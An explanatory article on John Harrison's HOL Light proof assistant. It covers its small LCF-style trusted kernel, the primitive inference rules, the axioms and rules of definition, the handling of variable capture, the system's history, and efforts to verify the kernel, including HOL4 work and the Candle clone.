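# John Harrison's HOL Light theorem prover and its small trusted kernel

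## Why Harrison built HOL Light, and how a kernel guards theorems

HOL Light is a proof assistant, a program that people or other programs use to build formal proofs, which the machine checks step by step. John Harrison wrote it at the University of Cambridge in the 1990s, and its development continues. Harrison and Lee (2025) published a new edition of the *HOL Light Tutorial* in October 2025. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a typed logic in which one can quantify over functions and predicates as well as individuals. Mathematicians have used HOL Light to check difficult proofs, and engineers have used it to show that hardware and software meet their specifications.

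A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Checking one requires no judgement, so a machine can do it. Writing one out in full is laborious, and theorem provers differ in how much of that work they automate. In *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk describe a spectrum from programs that only check a detailed human proof to highly automated ones that need only some guidance. A HOL Light user typically breaks a problem down by hand into pieces simple enough for the program to prove.

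Published proofs sometimes turn out to be faulty despite peer review. Proofs that an algorithm or protocol is correct are even more prone to error, since they tend to be messy and are often written by people who did not train as mathematicians. Checking proofs by machine can catch such errors, but it gives little assurance if the checking program is itself wrong. Harrison raises this problem in his 2006 paper *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, whose introduction ends with the question "Who checks the checker?" He sets hardware faults aside as rare and well controlled, and sees the checking program and the software it runs on as the weak point. Serious provers are large programs, and at least once someone announced that a prover had solved an open problem when it had only hit a bug.

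Many practitioners do not worry much about bugs in provers. In his slides for the same paper, Harrison (2006) describes what he calls the robust view, which is that provers do have bugs, but the bugs seldom produce an apparent proof of a real result, and even the flakiest prover is far more reliable than most hand proofs. HOL Light is for people who want more assurance than that. In *Verifying the Verifier*, Harrison (2005) gives two ways to get it. One is to verify the prover's own code, which nobody had yet done for a prover of industrial scale. The other, which HOL Light uses, is to arrange the program so that only a small part of it has to be trusted. In HOL Light, only the kernel can create theorems, and it has ten primitive rules of inference and about 400 lines of code.

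### Theorems as a protected type

The LCF approach, named after the 1970s prover Edinburgh LCF, lets everyone ignore the code outside the kernel. It relies on the type system of a programming language, which for HOL Light is OCaml. Every OCaml value has a type, such as integer or string, and the type checker rejects code that uses a value of one type where another is required.

HOL Light adds its own types for logical objects. A value of type `term` is a mathematical expression, which may be a false statement such as `2 + 2 = 5`. A value of type `thm` is a theorem, which consists of a statement and the assumptions from which it follows. Logicians write this as Γ ⊢ p, where Γ is the set of assumptions and p is the conclusion.

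An inference rule is then simply an OCaml function that returns a `thm`. The rule TRANS, for the transitivity of equality, has the type `thm -> thm -> thm`, which means that two theorems go in and a third comes out. Given

Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u,

it returns

Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u.

The user types `let th3 = TRANS th1 th2;;` and has a new theorem called `th3`. In *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, Harrison (2001) shows the few lines of code that implement such a rule in a toy kernel. The function compares the right-hand side of the first equation with the left-hand side of the second. If they agree, it combines the assumptions and builds the new equation. Otherwise, it stops with the message that the theorems don't match up.

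Code outside the kernel cannot skip the comparison and declare s = u, because `thm` is an abstract type. Other code can use values of this type but can create them only through the functions that its module provides. The kernel's source file, *fusion.ml* (Harrison, 2012), exposes the type only as `type thm`, which hides how it is constructed. Code outside the kernel can therefore obtain theorems only from the axioms, the primitive rules and the kernel's two principles of definition. Inside the kernel, a theorem is a list of assumptions paired with a conclusion. Any programmer could build such a pair, but OCaml reports a type error if they try to use it as a theorem.

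Users can inspect any theorem freely. The function `concl` returns a theorem's conclusion as an ordinary term, which the user can alter, but the result is only a term, not a theorem. Assuming a false statement doesn't let the user prove it unconditionally either. Harrison (2017), in *HOL Light Tutorial*, applies the primitive rule ASSUME to `2 + 2 = 5` and gets the theorem 2 + 2 = 5 ⊢ 2 + 2 = 5. This theorem is true and harmless because the false statement remains as an assumption to the left of the turnstile.

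### Why bugs outside the kernel do little harm

Proving anything substantial at the level of TRANS would be close to unbearable. Users mostly call derived rules, programs outside the kernel that prove theorems by calling the primitive ones. A small example is SYM, which turns a theorem s = t into t = s. Harrison (2009), in his slides *HOL Light*, gives the code, which amounts to this:

1. Prove s = s, by the rule that everything equals itself.
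2. From s = t, derive that the statement "s = s" is equal to the statement "t = s", by putting t for the first s.
3. Since "s = s" is a theorem and equals "t = s", conclude t = s.

If the programmer had mistakenly used s = t instead of s = s in the last step, the primitive rule for that step would fail, because it requires a theorem that matches the left side of the equation. If the programmer had instead returned the result of the first step, the user would get s = s, which is useless but true. No mistake in SYM can produce a false theorem, because SYM can create theorems only by calling the kernel.

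The same reasoning applies to programs that nobody could check by eye. REAL_ARITH is a derived rule that proves facts of linear arithmetic over the real numbers. For example, it can prove unaided that |(a + b) − c| < d + e whenever |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d. Harrison's 2009 overview paper, *HOL Light*, says the rule takes several dozen pages of code. A bug in that code would normally make the rule raise an exception and return nothing. At worst, the rule would return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, and a simple check on the result guards against that. In the system's old user manual, which ManualsOnline hosts under the mistaken title *Cambridge University Press 1.1 Time Clock User Manual*, Harrison describes the whole system as a tower of such functions that any user can extend.

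Programs outside HOL Light can help with proofs without having to be trusted. In the tutorial, Harrison connects HOL Light to Maxima, a computer algebra system, and uses Maxima to factor x⁶ − 1. Maxima returns four factors with no proof. A derived rule in HOL Light then proves, by primitive inference, that their product equals the original polynomial. If Maxima had been wrong, the proof would have failed. This approach also saves time, because finding an answer is often much harder than checking it.

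Every proof has to pass through the kernel as primitive inferences, which takes time. One problem that Harrison gives to REAL_ARITH expands into about 50,000 of them, and some large proofs need hundreds of millions. In the 2005 slides, he concedes that this approach slows the prover and restricts how one can program it, but reports that it works well in practice.

Trusting the whole system comes down to trusting the primitive rules and OCaml, including its type checker. Anyone who can bypass the type checker can also bypass the kernel. An appendix to the old manual, also hosted on ManualsOnline, warns that users can save theorems to a file and reload them with the programming language's own facilities, but should not, because this subverts the usual way of constructing values of type `thm`.

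### The de Bruijn criterion

Another way to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted is to have the prover output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Readers then need to trust only the separate checker, however large or buggy the prover is. A system that can produce such proofs meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who developed the early proof checker Automath in 1967 and 1968.

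Harrison argues that an LCF prover meets the criterion in a sense, because it generates a complete proof. The kernel checks each step as it is made, but the prover does not keep the proof. He compares the kernel to that of an operating system, the only code that may run in the processor's privileged mode. With a stored proof object, a sceptic can repeat the check years later using their own program, in a language of their choice. A HOL Light session normally keeps no proof to inspect, so the sceptic has to trust that kernel on that copy of OCaml, but nobody has to store the proof. It is also straightforward to make an LCF kernel record its steps, and the HOL Light distribution includes a system by Steven Obua that does so.

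### From Edinburgh LCF to HOL Light

The LCF approach began with a memory problem, as Gordon, who took part in the work, recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. In 1972 Robin Milner, then at Stanford, built a proof checker for the Logic of Computable Functions, which Dana Scott had devised in 1969 for reasoning about recursively defined functions. Stanford LCF stored every proof as a data structure, and the proofs used up the machine's memory. It also had a fixed set of commands that users could not easily extend.

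Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both faults. The new system would carry out the steps of a proof but keep only the theorem, like a lecturer who erases earlier lines to make room on a small blackboard. Since the proof was not stored, Milner used an abstract type to guarantee that there had been one. He and his assistants designed a programming language, ML, so that users could write their own proof commands, and gave it strict type checking so that this guarantee would hold. OCaml is a descendant of ML.

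Mike Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, moved to Cambridge in 1981. Larry Paulson, also at Cambridge, worked with Gérard Huet in France to turn the program into Cambridge LCF by about 1985. Gordon wanted to verify hardware. An electrical signal is naturally a function from time to values, and a device is a relation between such functions, so statements about devices quantify over functions and call for higher-order logic. Gordon created HOL by adapting Cambridge LCF to that logic. He reused as much of the old code as he could, even choosing a primitive rule of substitution to suit it, and admits that the logic "ended up with a rather ad hoc formal basis".

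The stable release, HOL88, came out in 1988 and gained users around the world. Its higher layers were written in ML, but according to Harrison and colleagues, most of the underlying operations on terms were in old, obscure Lisp, much of it probably written by Milner in the 1970s. Konrad Slind, working under Graham Birtwistle at the University of Calgary, rewrote the system in Standard ML as hol90. Gordon dates its first release to around 1990, and *The HOL System DESCRIPTION* gives the same year.

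Slind's version dealt with the old code, and HOL Light reworked the logic too. Harrison and Slind began by distilling the simple core of HOL from hol90, according to the acknowledgements in the old manual on ManualsOnline. Harrison wrote the rest over several years and eventually replaced practically all of the hol90 code. Gordon credits the two men jointly with redesigning the primitive constants, axioms and rules. HOL Light was written in CAML Light, a small dialect of ML from the French institute INRIA, and ran on an ordinary PC. It was faster than HOL88 and a little slower than hol90.

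Harrison presented HOL Light in November 1996, at the first conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design. In his slides, *HOL Light* (Harrison, 1996), he traces the system's descent from Edinburgh LCF and repeats Slind's joke that the user controls the means of production (of theorems). In the accompanying short paper, also titled *HOL Light* (Harrison, 1996), he argues for the system's flexibility. Many verification tools limit users to one set of facilities and one style of interaction. HOL Light offered both a style close to textbook proof for abstract mathematics and automated procedures for long mechanical calculations. Harrison wanted to verify floating-point arithmetic, which required both.

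On the project's home page, *The HOL Light theorem prover*, Harrison contrasts HOL Light's "much simpler logical core" and small amount of legacy code with other versions of HOL. The old manual recommends it to people who really want to understand how the system works or to build proving tools for their own applications. By 2009 Harrison was also recommending it as a platform for experiments, and could point to other researchers who had used it to try out new logical foundations and a new system architecture. He acknowledged at the same time that the interface "feels spartan and not user-friendly" and drops users straight into a programming language.

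## The logic and code of the kernel

HOL Light's logic is a version of simple type theory, which Alonzo Church published in 1940. Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations*, puts the kernel at 430 lines of code. The source file, *fusion.ml*, is longer (671 lines in Harrison's 2012 version) because it also has comments, blank lines and a few helper functions after the kernel. The ten primitive rules take up about 40 of those lines. Most of the rest deals with types, variable names and substitution, where mistakes are easier to make.

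### Types, terms and sequents

Every expression in the logic has a type. The kernel starts with `bool`, whose values are true and false, and with function types, written σ → τ for functions from any type σ to any type τ. A later file adds `ind`, a type of otherwise unspecified "individuals". Types can also contain type variables, such as α, which stand for any type and let one theorem cover many types.

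Expressions, or terms, come in only four kinds, which Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations (part 2/3)*, lists with examples:

- variables, each with a type, such as x : bool
- constants, such as =
- applications of a function to an argument, such as f x
- abstractions, such as λx. x + 1, which is the function that takes x to x + 1.

The variable x in λx. x + 1 is bound, so its name makes no difference, and λy. y + 1 is the same function. A variable that no λ binds is free. Two variables with the same name but different types count as different variables.

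The kernel starts with only one constant, equality, which has type `α → α → bool`. Equality takes its arguments one at a time, so `(=) s` is a function that tests whether its argument equals `s`, and `s = t` is a more readable way to write `(=) s t`. Statements are terms of type `bool`, so an equation between two statements means "if and only if".

OCaml code outside the kernel can take terms apart but can build them only through kernel functions. One of these, `mk_comb`, applies a function to an argument and fails if the argument has the wrong type, so the rules never receive a badly typed term. In a theorem Γ ⊢ p, also called a sequent, the conclusion p and all the assumptions in Γ are terms of type `bool`.

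### The ten primitive rules

The table gives the rules as they appear in Harrison's 2009 overview, with the conditions that the code checks or enforces. The notation p[t/x] means p with t in place of every free x.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Side conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFL | none | ⊢ t = t | none |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u | both copies of t match, apart from the names of bound variables |
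| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v) | s is a function that accepts arguments of u's type |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) | x is not free in Γ |
| BETA | none | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t | the argument is the bound variable itself |
| ASSUME | none | {p} ⊢ p | p has type `bool` |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q | both copies of p match, apart from the names of bound variables |
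| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q | none |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p | Γ[t/x] ⊢ p[t/x] | t has the same type as x; no free variable of t becomes bound |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | Γ[τ/α] ⊢ p[τ/α] | no free variable becomes bound |

The condition on ABS is easy to overlook. According to the old manual on ManualsOnline, the two functions are equal only if the proof that s = t used no special properties of x. Without the condition, ABS could turn x = 0 ⊢ x = 0 into x = 0 ⊢ (λx. x) = (λx. 0). INST could then substitute 0 for the free x, turning the assumption into 0 = 0, which is provable. The function that returns its argument would then equal the function that always returns 0, and applying both to 1 would give 1 = 0.

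BETA only covers a function applied to its own bound variable, as in ⊢ (λx. x + 1) x = x + 1. INST extends this to other arguments by substituting them for the free x. Substituting 5 gives ⊢ (λx. x + 1) 5 = 5 + 1, because the substitution does not change the bound x.

DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE, the least familiar of the ten rules, derives p = q when p follows from q and q follows from p. It also lets users apply lemmas. Given a proof of p and a proof of q that assumes p, it removes that assumption and derives p = q, from which EQ_MP derives q.

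The kernel could do without TRANS, which Harrison included for efficiency. From ⊢ s = t and ⊢ t = u, a derived rule could use REFL to prove that the function (=) s equals itself, MK_COMB to get ⊢ (s = t) = (s = u), and EQ_MP to get ⊢ s = u. This would take three inferences instead of one, and proofs use this step constantly.

### Building logic from equality

None of the ten rules mentions "and", "implies" or "for all". HOL Light defines these with equality and λ, writing T for "true":

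- T is (λp. p) = (λp. p).
- p ∧ q is (λf. f p q) = (λf. f T T).
- p ⇒ q is (p ∧ q) = p.
- ∀x. P x is P = (λx. T).

The definition of T is an arbitrary equation that REFL can prove. The definition of "and" compares two functions, each of which takes an f and applies it to a pair of arguments. If p and q are both true, the functions are the same. Conversely, if the functions are the same, choosing an f that returns its first argument shows that p = T, and choosing one that returns its second shows that q = T. The definition of "implies" works because p implies q exactly when "p and q" has the same truth value as p. A predicate P holds of everything when it is the function that always returns T.

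The other connectives are defined from these. "False", written F, is ∀p. p, the claim that every statement is true, and ¬p is p ⇒ F. The statement p ∨ q means that any r that follows from p and also from q is true.

In full, the derived rule SYM, which turns ⊢ s = t into ⊢ t = s, takes five primitive inferences:

1. REFL gives ⊢ (=) = (=).
2. MK_COMB applies the two sides of step 1 to the two sides of ⊢ s = t, giving ⊢ ((=) s) = ((=) t).
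3. REFL gives ⊢ s = s.
4. MK_COMB applies the two sides of step 2 to the two sides of step 3, giving ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s).
5. EQ_MP uses steps 4 and 3 to give ⊢ t = s.

HOL Light combines the first two steps into a derived rule, AP_TERM, which applies any function to both sides of an equation. The old manual on ManualsOnline gives its two-line code.

HOL Light next proves T itself, in the source file *bool.ml* (Debian, 2012). The definition of T gives ⊢ T = ((λp. p) = (λp. p)), which SYM reverses to ⊢ ((λp. p) = (λp. p)) = T. REFL proves the left-hand side, and EQ_MP then derives ⊢ T. The proof takes seven inferences, five of them inside SYM.

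HOL Light derives the usual rules of logic in the same way. Suppose a user has proved ∀x. P x and wants P a for a particular a. Unfolding the definition of ∀ gives P = (λx. T). Applying both sides to a with MK_COMB and simplifying gives P a = T. SYM reverses this equation, and EQ_MP with ⊢ T gives P a.

### The three axioms

These rules and definitions are enough for a fair amount of mathematics, according to *PRIMITIVE BASIS OF HOL LIGHT*, a chapter of the old manual on ManualsOnline. HOL Light adds three axioms for general use.

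The axiom of extensionality, (λx. t x) = t, implies that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every argument. If f x = g x with no assumptions about x, ABS gives (λx. f x) = (λx. g x), and the axiom reduces this to f = g. Harrison calls it largely a matter of taste whether to count the axiom as mathematics or as part of the logic.

The axiom of choice introduces a constant, ε, which takes a predicate and returns a value. The axiom is P x ⇒ P (ε P), so if anything satisfies P, then ε P does. If nothing does, ε P is still some value of the right type, but the axiom gives no information about it.

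Without this axiom the logic is intuitionistic, so one cannot prove in general that a statement p is either true or false. The axiom makes p ∨ ¬p provable, by an argument that goes back to Radu Diaconescu in 1975. Let U be the predicate "b = T or p" and V the predicate "b = F or p", where b is a boolean. T satisfies U and F satisfies V, so by the axiom ε U satisfies U and ε V satisfies V. Then either p is true, or ε U = T and ε V = F. In the second case p must be false, because if p were true, U and V would both hold of everything. They would then be the same predicate by extensionality, so ε U would equal ε V, and T would equal F.

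Under the axiom of infinity, which Harrison writes out in the 2006 paper, there is a function from `ind` to `ind` that takes different values to different values but does not reach every value. No such function exists on a finite type. On the natural numbers, adding one is an example, since it never reaches 0.

Later files, rather than the kernel file, add these axioms with three calls to `new_axiom`, a kernel function that turns any term of type `bool` into a theorem. Users can also call it, even on a false statement, but the kernel keeps a list of all axioms, which anyone can print.

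### The two rules of definition

Harrison says that users of Edinburgh LCF normally defined new things by adding axioms, and could quite easily assert axioms that contradicted each other. Gordon's HOL replaced this with rules of definition that cannot introduce a contradiction. HOL Light has two such rules, which together with the ten inference rules and `new_axiom` make 13 ways to create a theorem. All 13 appear by name in Debian's *fusion.ml.diff* (2019), a patch that makes the kernel record its proofs.

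The rule for constants takes an equation c = t, creates the constant c and returns ⊢ c = t as a theorem. The help page *new_basic_definition* uses it to define googolplex as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The name c must be new, since otherwise someone could define c as 0 and later as 1. The term t must have no free variables, since INST could turn ⊢ c = x into both ⊢ c = 0 and ⊢ c = 1.

There is one more condition, which early versions of HOL lacked: every type variable in t must also appear in the type of c. Suppose someone could define a constant c of type `bool` by

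⊢ c = (∀x y : α. x = y),

so that c means "any two elements of type α are equal". INST_TYPE can put any type for α. With a one-element type, the right-hand side is true, so c is true. With `bool`, the right-hand side is false, because T and F are different, so c is false. The type of c contains no α, so both substitutions leave c unchanged, and the two results contradict each other.

The kernel rejects this definition with the message that type variables are "not reflected in constant". It would accept a constant d of type α → bool, defined as the function that ignores its argument and returns ∀x y : α. x = y. When INST_TYPE replaces α on the right side of the definition, it also replaces it in the type of d. The two substitutions then give facts about different instances of d, which can have different values.

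The rule for types creates a new type that corresponds one-to-one with a nonempty part of an existing type, as Debian's *new_basic_type_definition.doc* (2019) describes it. The user chooses a predicate P on the existing type and supplies a theorem ⊢ P t, with no assumptions, to show that at least one value satisfies it. The kernel creates the new type and two functions, `rep` from the new type to the old one and `abs` in the other direction, and returns two theorems:

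⊢ abs (rep a) = a

⊢ P r = (rep (abs r) = r)

The theorem `⊢ P t` is required because an empty type would lead to a contradiction. Suppose no value satisfied `P`. For any `a` of the new type, `abs (rep a) = a`, and applying `rep` to both sides gives `rep (abs (rep a)) = rep a`. The other theorem, with `rep a` in place of `r`, then gives `P (rep a)`, which contradicts the assumption that no value satisfies `P`. The logic cannot express the possibility that no such `a` exists.

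If the predicate P contains type variables, the new type takes all of them as parameters. This prevents the same kind of contradiction as the condition on constants.

### Replacing type variables

INST_TYPE is three lines long, but it relies on the function `inst`, which has the most intricate code in the kernel. The difficulty is variable capture, which happens when a substitution puts a free variable inside a λ that binds a variable of the same name.

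Ordinary substitution has the same problem in a simpler form. Substituting x for y in λx. x + y should give a function that adds the free variable x to its argument. Just replacing y with x would give λx. x + x, which doubles its argument. The kernel therefore renames the bound variable first and returns λx'. x' + x.

With types, capture can happen even though no letter changes. Consider

λx : bool. (x : α).

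In λx : bool. (x : α), the x after the dot has type α, so the λ does not bind it. The function ignores its boolean argument and always returns the value of this free x. Naively substituting `bool` for α would give λx : bool. (x : bool), where the two variables are the same, so the constant function would become the identity function.

That mistake would make every statement provable. BETA and INST prove that the original function, applied to any boolean b, gives x : α. The naive substitution would turn this theorem into (λx : bool. x) b = x, which implies b = x for any booleans b and x. Putting T for b and F for x gives T = F, and EQ_MP then proves F from ⊢ T.

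To prevent this, `inst` keeps a list of the enclosing bound variables, with each variable's old form next to its new one. On this example it works as follows:

1. It reaches the λ and records that the bound variable x : bool is still x : bool after the substitution.
2. It reaches the inner variable x : α and changes it to x : bool.
3. It looks up x : bool in the list and finds that this variable stood for x : bool before, not for x : α. A free variable is about to become bound, so `inst` raises an exception called `Clash` that carries the variable.
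4. The code for the λ catches the exception. The variable in it is the one that this λ binds, so the code picks an unused name and changes the term to λx' : bool. (x : α).
5. It starts again on the new term. The inner variable becomes x : bool, which no longer matches any bound variable, and the result is λx' : bool. (x : bool), still a constant function.

If several λs surround the variable, each one passes the exception outwards unless the clash is with its own variable. In step 5, `inst` calls itself on a term as large as the one it started with, but this doesn't cause an endless loop because, as Harrison notes, the choice of the new name rules out another exception of the same kind. The code is harder to read because it also avoids unnecessary copying. If a substitution leaves part of a term unchanged, `inst` returns the original part.

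### What the kernel leaves out

The kernel has no numbers, lists or recursive functions, and HOL Light builds all of them with the rules above. *HOL Light from the foundations (part 2/3)* (Harrison, 2023) describes how it builds the natural numbers. The axiom of infinity supplies a function from `ind` to itself that gives different outputs for different inputs and never outputs at least one element of `ind`. HOL Light takes one such missed element as zero and the function as "add one". It then defines the smallest collection that contains zero and is closed under the function, and uses the rule for types to turn this collection into the type `num`.

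HOL Light represents a number such as 6 in binary rather than as a constant, using one function that takes n to 2n and another that takes n to 2n + 1. The printer displays the result as an ordinary numeral. HOL Light does arithmetic on these numerals by proof, which Harrison says is far slower than machine arithmetic but fast enough for most purposes.

HOL Light constructs the real numbers from sequences of natural numbers. It uses sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … for which there is a bound B such that |m·xₙ − n·xₘ| ≤ B(m + n) for all m and n. This condition ensures that xₙ/n converges, and the sequence represents the limit. For example, taking xₙ as n√2 rounded down gives √2. To add two numbers, HOL Light adds their sequences term by term, and to multiply them it uses one sequence to index the other. Sequences with the same limit count as the same number, and pairs of these numbers, read as differences,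 give the negative reals. Once Harrison has proved the standard properties of the reals from this definition, later proofs can rely on those properties instead of the definition.

Many provers build recursive types and functions into the trusted code, and in Harrison's view they "very often get them wrong". An equation can look like a definition even though no function satisfies it, such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 on the natural numbers. A prover that accepted this equation as an axiom could prove 0 = 1. In HOL Light, a derived rule has to prove that a suitable function exists before defining it.

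For a recursive type, such as binary trees with numbers at the leaves, the derived rule `define_type` constructs the type and proves two theorems. One allows proofs by induction on trees, and the other guarantees that functions defined by recursion on trees exist. For more general recursion, the rule `define` looks for an ordering that makes the argument smaller at each recursive call. It finds one automatically for the Fibonacci numbers.

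Some recursive definitions need no ordering. Harrison's example is the Collatz function, which halves an even n and replaces an odd n by 3n + 1, until it reaches 1 or less. HOL Light can accept this definition without a proof that the process always stops, because the function returns the result of each recursive call unchanged. If the process never stopped for some n, the function could take the same arbitrary value at every number along the way, and the defining equation would still hold.

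## How far the kernel can be trusted

Harrison divides past errors in the trusted code of HOL provers into two kinds. Some were errors in the logic, such as a missing condition on type variables that let early versions of HOL accept a contradictory definition. Others were errors in the code, where functions that carry out logical operations failed to rename bound variables and so captured free ones. Almost all the coding errors in HOL Light and other versions of HOL have involved renaming variables.

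In 2006 Harrison also knew of a gap in OCaml. HOL Light stores the names of variables and constants as OCaml strings, and at that time any OCaml program could overwrite the letters of a string in place. A program could change the name of a constant in a finished theorem and so produce a theorem that nobody had proved. OCaml has made strings immutable by default since version 4.06, released in 2017, which closes the gap for ordinary code. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) mentions a second loophole, "object magic", which defeats OCaml's type system. It is still part of OCaml, and a programmer can use it to pass off any statement as a theorem.

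### What a correct kernel leaves to trust

Even a kernel with no errors depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Harrison admits he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts these. Hales notes that alpha particles cause a steady stream of errors in computer memory, at a rate that depends partly on the computer's altitude.

Large verification projects state such assumptions explicitly. The operating system core seL4 has a proof of correctness checked in Isabelle/HOL, another LCF-style prover for higher-order logic. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the seL4 project, lists two assumptions about the proof itself: that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent, and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. The second is weaker than assuming that the prover has no bugs, since most bugs would not affect any given proof.

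A reader also has to check that the theorem means what it seems to mean, which requires reading the theorem and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. The kernel ensures that a theorem follows from the definitions, but it does not check whether the definitions match what the reader has in mind. If someone defines "prime" so that 1 counts as a prime, HOL Light can prove theorems about "primes" that are false of primes in the usual sense. In his 2006 slides, Harrison describes the "robust" view of prover bugs, which includes the point that mistakes in specification and modelling are more likely than mistakes in the prover.

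The way HOL Light displays a theorem can also be misleading. Abrahamsson (2022) points out in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* that users can install their own display functions. These functions are outside the kernel.

### Proving HOL Light correct in HOL Light

Harrison's slides also describe a "hawkish" view that it is unsatisfactory to urge others to use formal proof while developing provers casually. Following this view, he set out to verify the kernel. The logic might be unsound, the formal definitions of the rules might be wrong, or the code might have bugs. He planned to rule out all three at once by using sets to define what statements in the logic mean, and then proving that the code derives only true statements from true ones. He used HOL Light for the proof because he knew it best.

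Taken literally, this plan is impossible. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can, because it can prove anything. If HOL Light ever proved its own logic consistent, that would show that the logic is inconsistent. Harrison instead proved two similar results, after Rob Arthan pointed out the possibility:

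- HOL can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom, called I, can prove that all of HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model, which assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term of the type. Without the axiom of infinity, the model can assign `ind` a set with one element. `bool` has two elements, and there are nᵐ functions from a set of m elements to a set of n elements, so every type built from these is finite. All of them fit inside a single infinite set, which HOL can provide.

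With the axiom of infinity, `ind` must be an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. The type `ind → bool` is then as large as the set of all sets of natural numbers, `(ind → bool) → bool` is larger again, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these. The axiom I supplies such a set. It is larger than the set of natural numbers, and whenever a set is smaller than it, the set of all that set's subsets is smaller than it too. Harrison sees nothing dubious in this, because standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

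The rest of the argument is almost the same in both cases. Harrison showed that each of the ten primitive rules preserves truth in the model, so every provable statement is true in the model. Since some statements are false in it, not every statement is provable.

To connect this result to the program, Harrison translated the kernel's data types and functions into definitions in the logic. Most functions carried over almost line by line. The hardest was `inst`, which replaces type variables, because functions in the logic cannot raise exceptions as the OCaml code does. His version returns a value labelled as either a finished term or a clash, and each step passes any clash on explicitly. He left out the OCaml code's tests for identical objects in memory, which avoid unnecessary copying, because the logic cannot express them.

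The most complex lemma in the proof concerns this function. It shows that replacing α with `bool` in a term gives a term that means what the original means when α stands for `bool`. Harrison was pleased to have finally convinced himself that the renaming code was right, since "this is where our practical worries lay".

The largest omission was definitions. Harrison's model has a fixed set of types and constants and treats "and", "or" and the other logical operators as abbreviations. It therefore does not cover the kernel's two rules of definition, even though one of the known errors in HOL was in such a rule. The model also does not account for OCaml functions that might run forever, and it would not have revealed the problem with mutable strings. Abrahamsson adds that the model has no formal link to the OCaml program that people run.

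Harrison calls the work a proof of concept. Hales goes further and believes that the kernel "does not have a single bug". His reasons include this work, the kernel's small size, and the many people, himself included, who have read the kernel. The proof alone does not justify that conclusion because of its omissions.

The proof is also open to the charge of circularity, since a bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison replies that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had met elsewhere turned up in this proof. He adds that Steven Obua's system for recording HOL Light proofs makes it possible to check the same proof in Isabelle/HOL, whose internal design is different enough that it is unlikely to have the same bug. Hales reports that two other provers, HOL Zero and HOL4, have rechecked the proof.

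The first result also leaves out the axiom of infinity, which most mathematics needs. Harrison argues that this hardly matters for finding bugs, because errors in renaming variables lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom.

### Definitions and a verified kernel

The two largest gaps in Harrison's proof were that it did not cover definitions and was not linked to a real program. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, fills both gaps using HOL4, a descendant of Gordon's HOL system.

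Kumar and colleagues treat each definition as a step that extends a theory. A step is safe if every model of the theory before it can be extended to a model of the theory after it. For a new type, the extended model uses the elements of the existing type that satisfy the user's predicate P, and the theorem ⊢ P t guarantees that there is at least one. For a new constant, the model uses the value of the term that defines it. No general proof of safety is possible for `new_axiom`, since a user can assert anything with it, so they deal with HOL Light's three standard axioms one by one.

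Researchers produced a version of the kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose behaviour has an exact mathematical definition. They first wrote the kernel's functions in the logic of HOL4, closely following Harrison's OCaml code, including its exceptions and stored lists of constants and types. They proved that these functions return only theorems that the rules of HOL Light's logic allow. A tool then translated each function into CakeML and produced a proof that the translation computes the same results.

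Kumar and colleagues write what they need into their theorems as assumptions, whereas Harrison added an axiom to HOL Light for his second result. All their main results assume a membership relation that obeys Zermelo's axioms for set theory, apart from his axiom of infinity. One can prove in HOL that such a relation exists by treating natural numbers as sets. The number n counts as a member of m if the nth binary digit of m is 1, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so it represents the set {1, 2}.

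Every set in this example is finite. Proving that HOL with its axiom of infinity is consistent requires a second assumption, that some set is infinite, and HOL cannot prove that both assumptions hold together. But Gödel's theorem does not prevent HOL from proving that its rules are sound, because soundness means that the rules preserve truth in every model, which would hold even if there were no models.

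The work also revealed several errors in an earlier formal description of what HOL's statements mean. The developers of ProofPower, another HOL prover, had written that description in the early 1990s without formally proving anything about it.

### Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light

The verified kernel was still just a collection of functions. In an LCF prover, users run their own programs alongside the kernel, and Kumar and colleagues had not yet proved that these programs could not forge a theorem. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, present a complete prover for which they have proved this. Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML and accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax. Abrahamsson's thesis describes the proof, which has three main steps:

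1. Take any program that begins with the kernel and obeys a few simple restrictions, such as not calling the kernel's internal constructors. It can obtain types, terms and theorems only through the kernel's functions.
2. Candle's interactive loop reads what the user types, checks it, compiles it and runs it. The loop enforces the restrictions from step 1 and never crashes with a type error.
3. The CakeML compiler, which is itself verified, produces machine code that behaves like the source program.

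The first step turns the usual argument for the LCF approach into a theorem. That argument relies on OCaml's type checker in HOL Light, and on both the type system and checks on the user's input in Candle.

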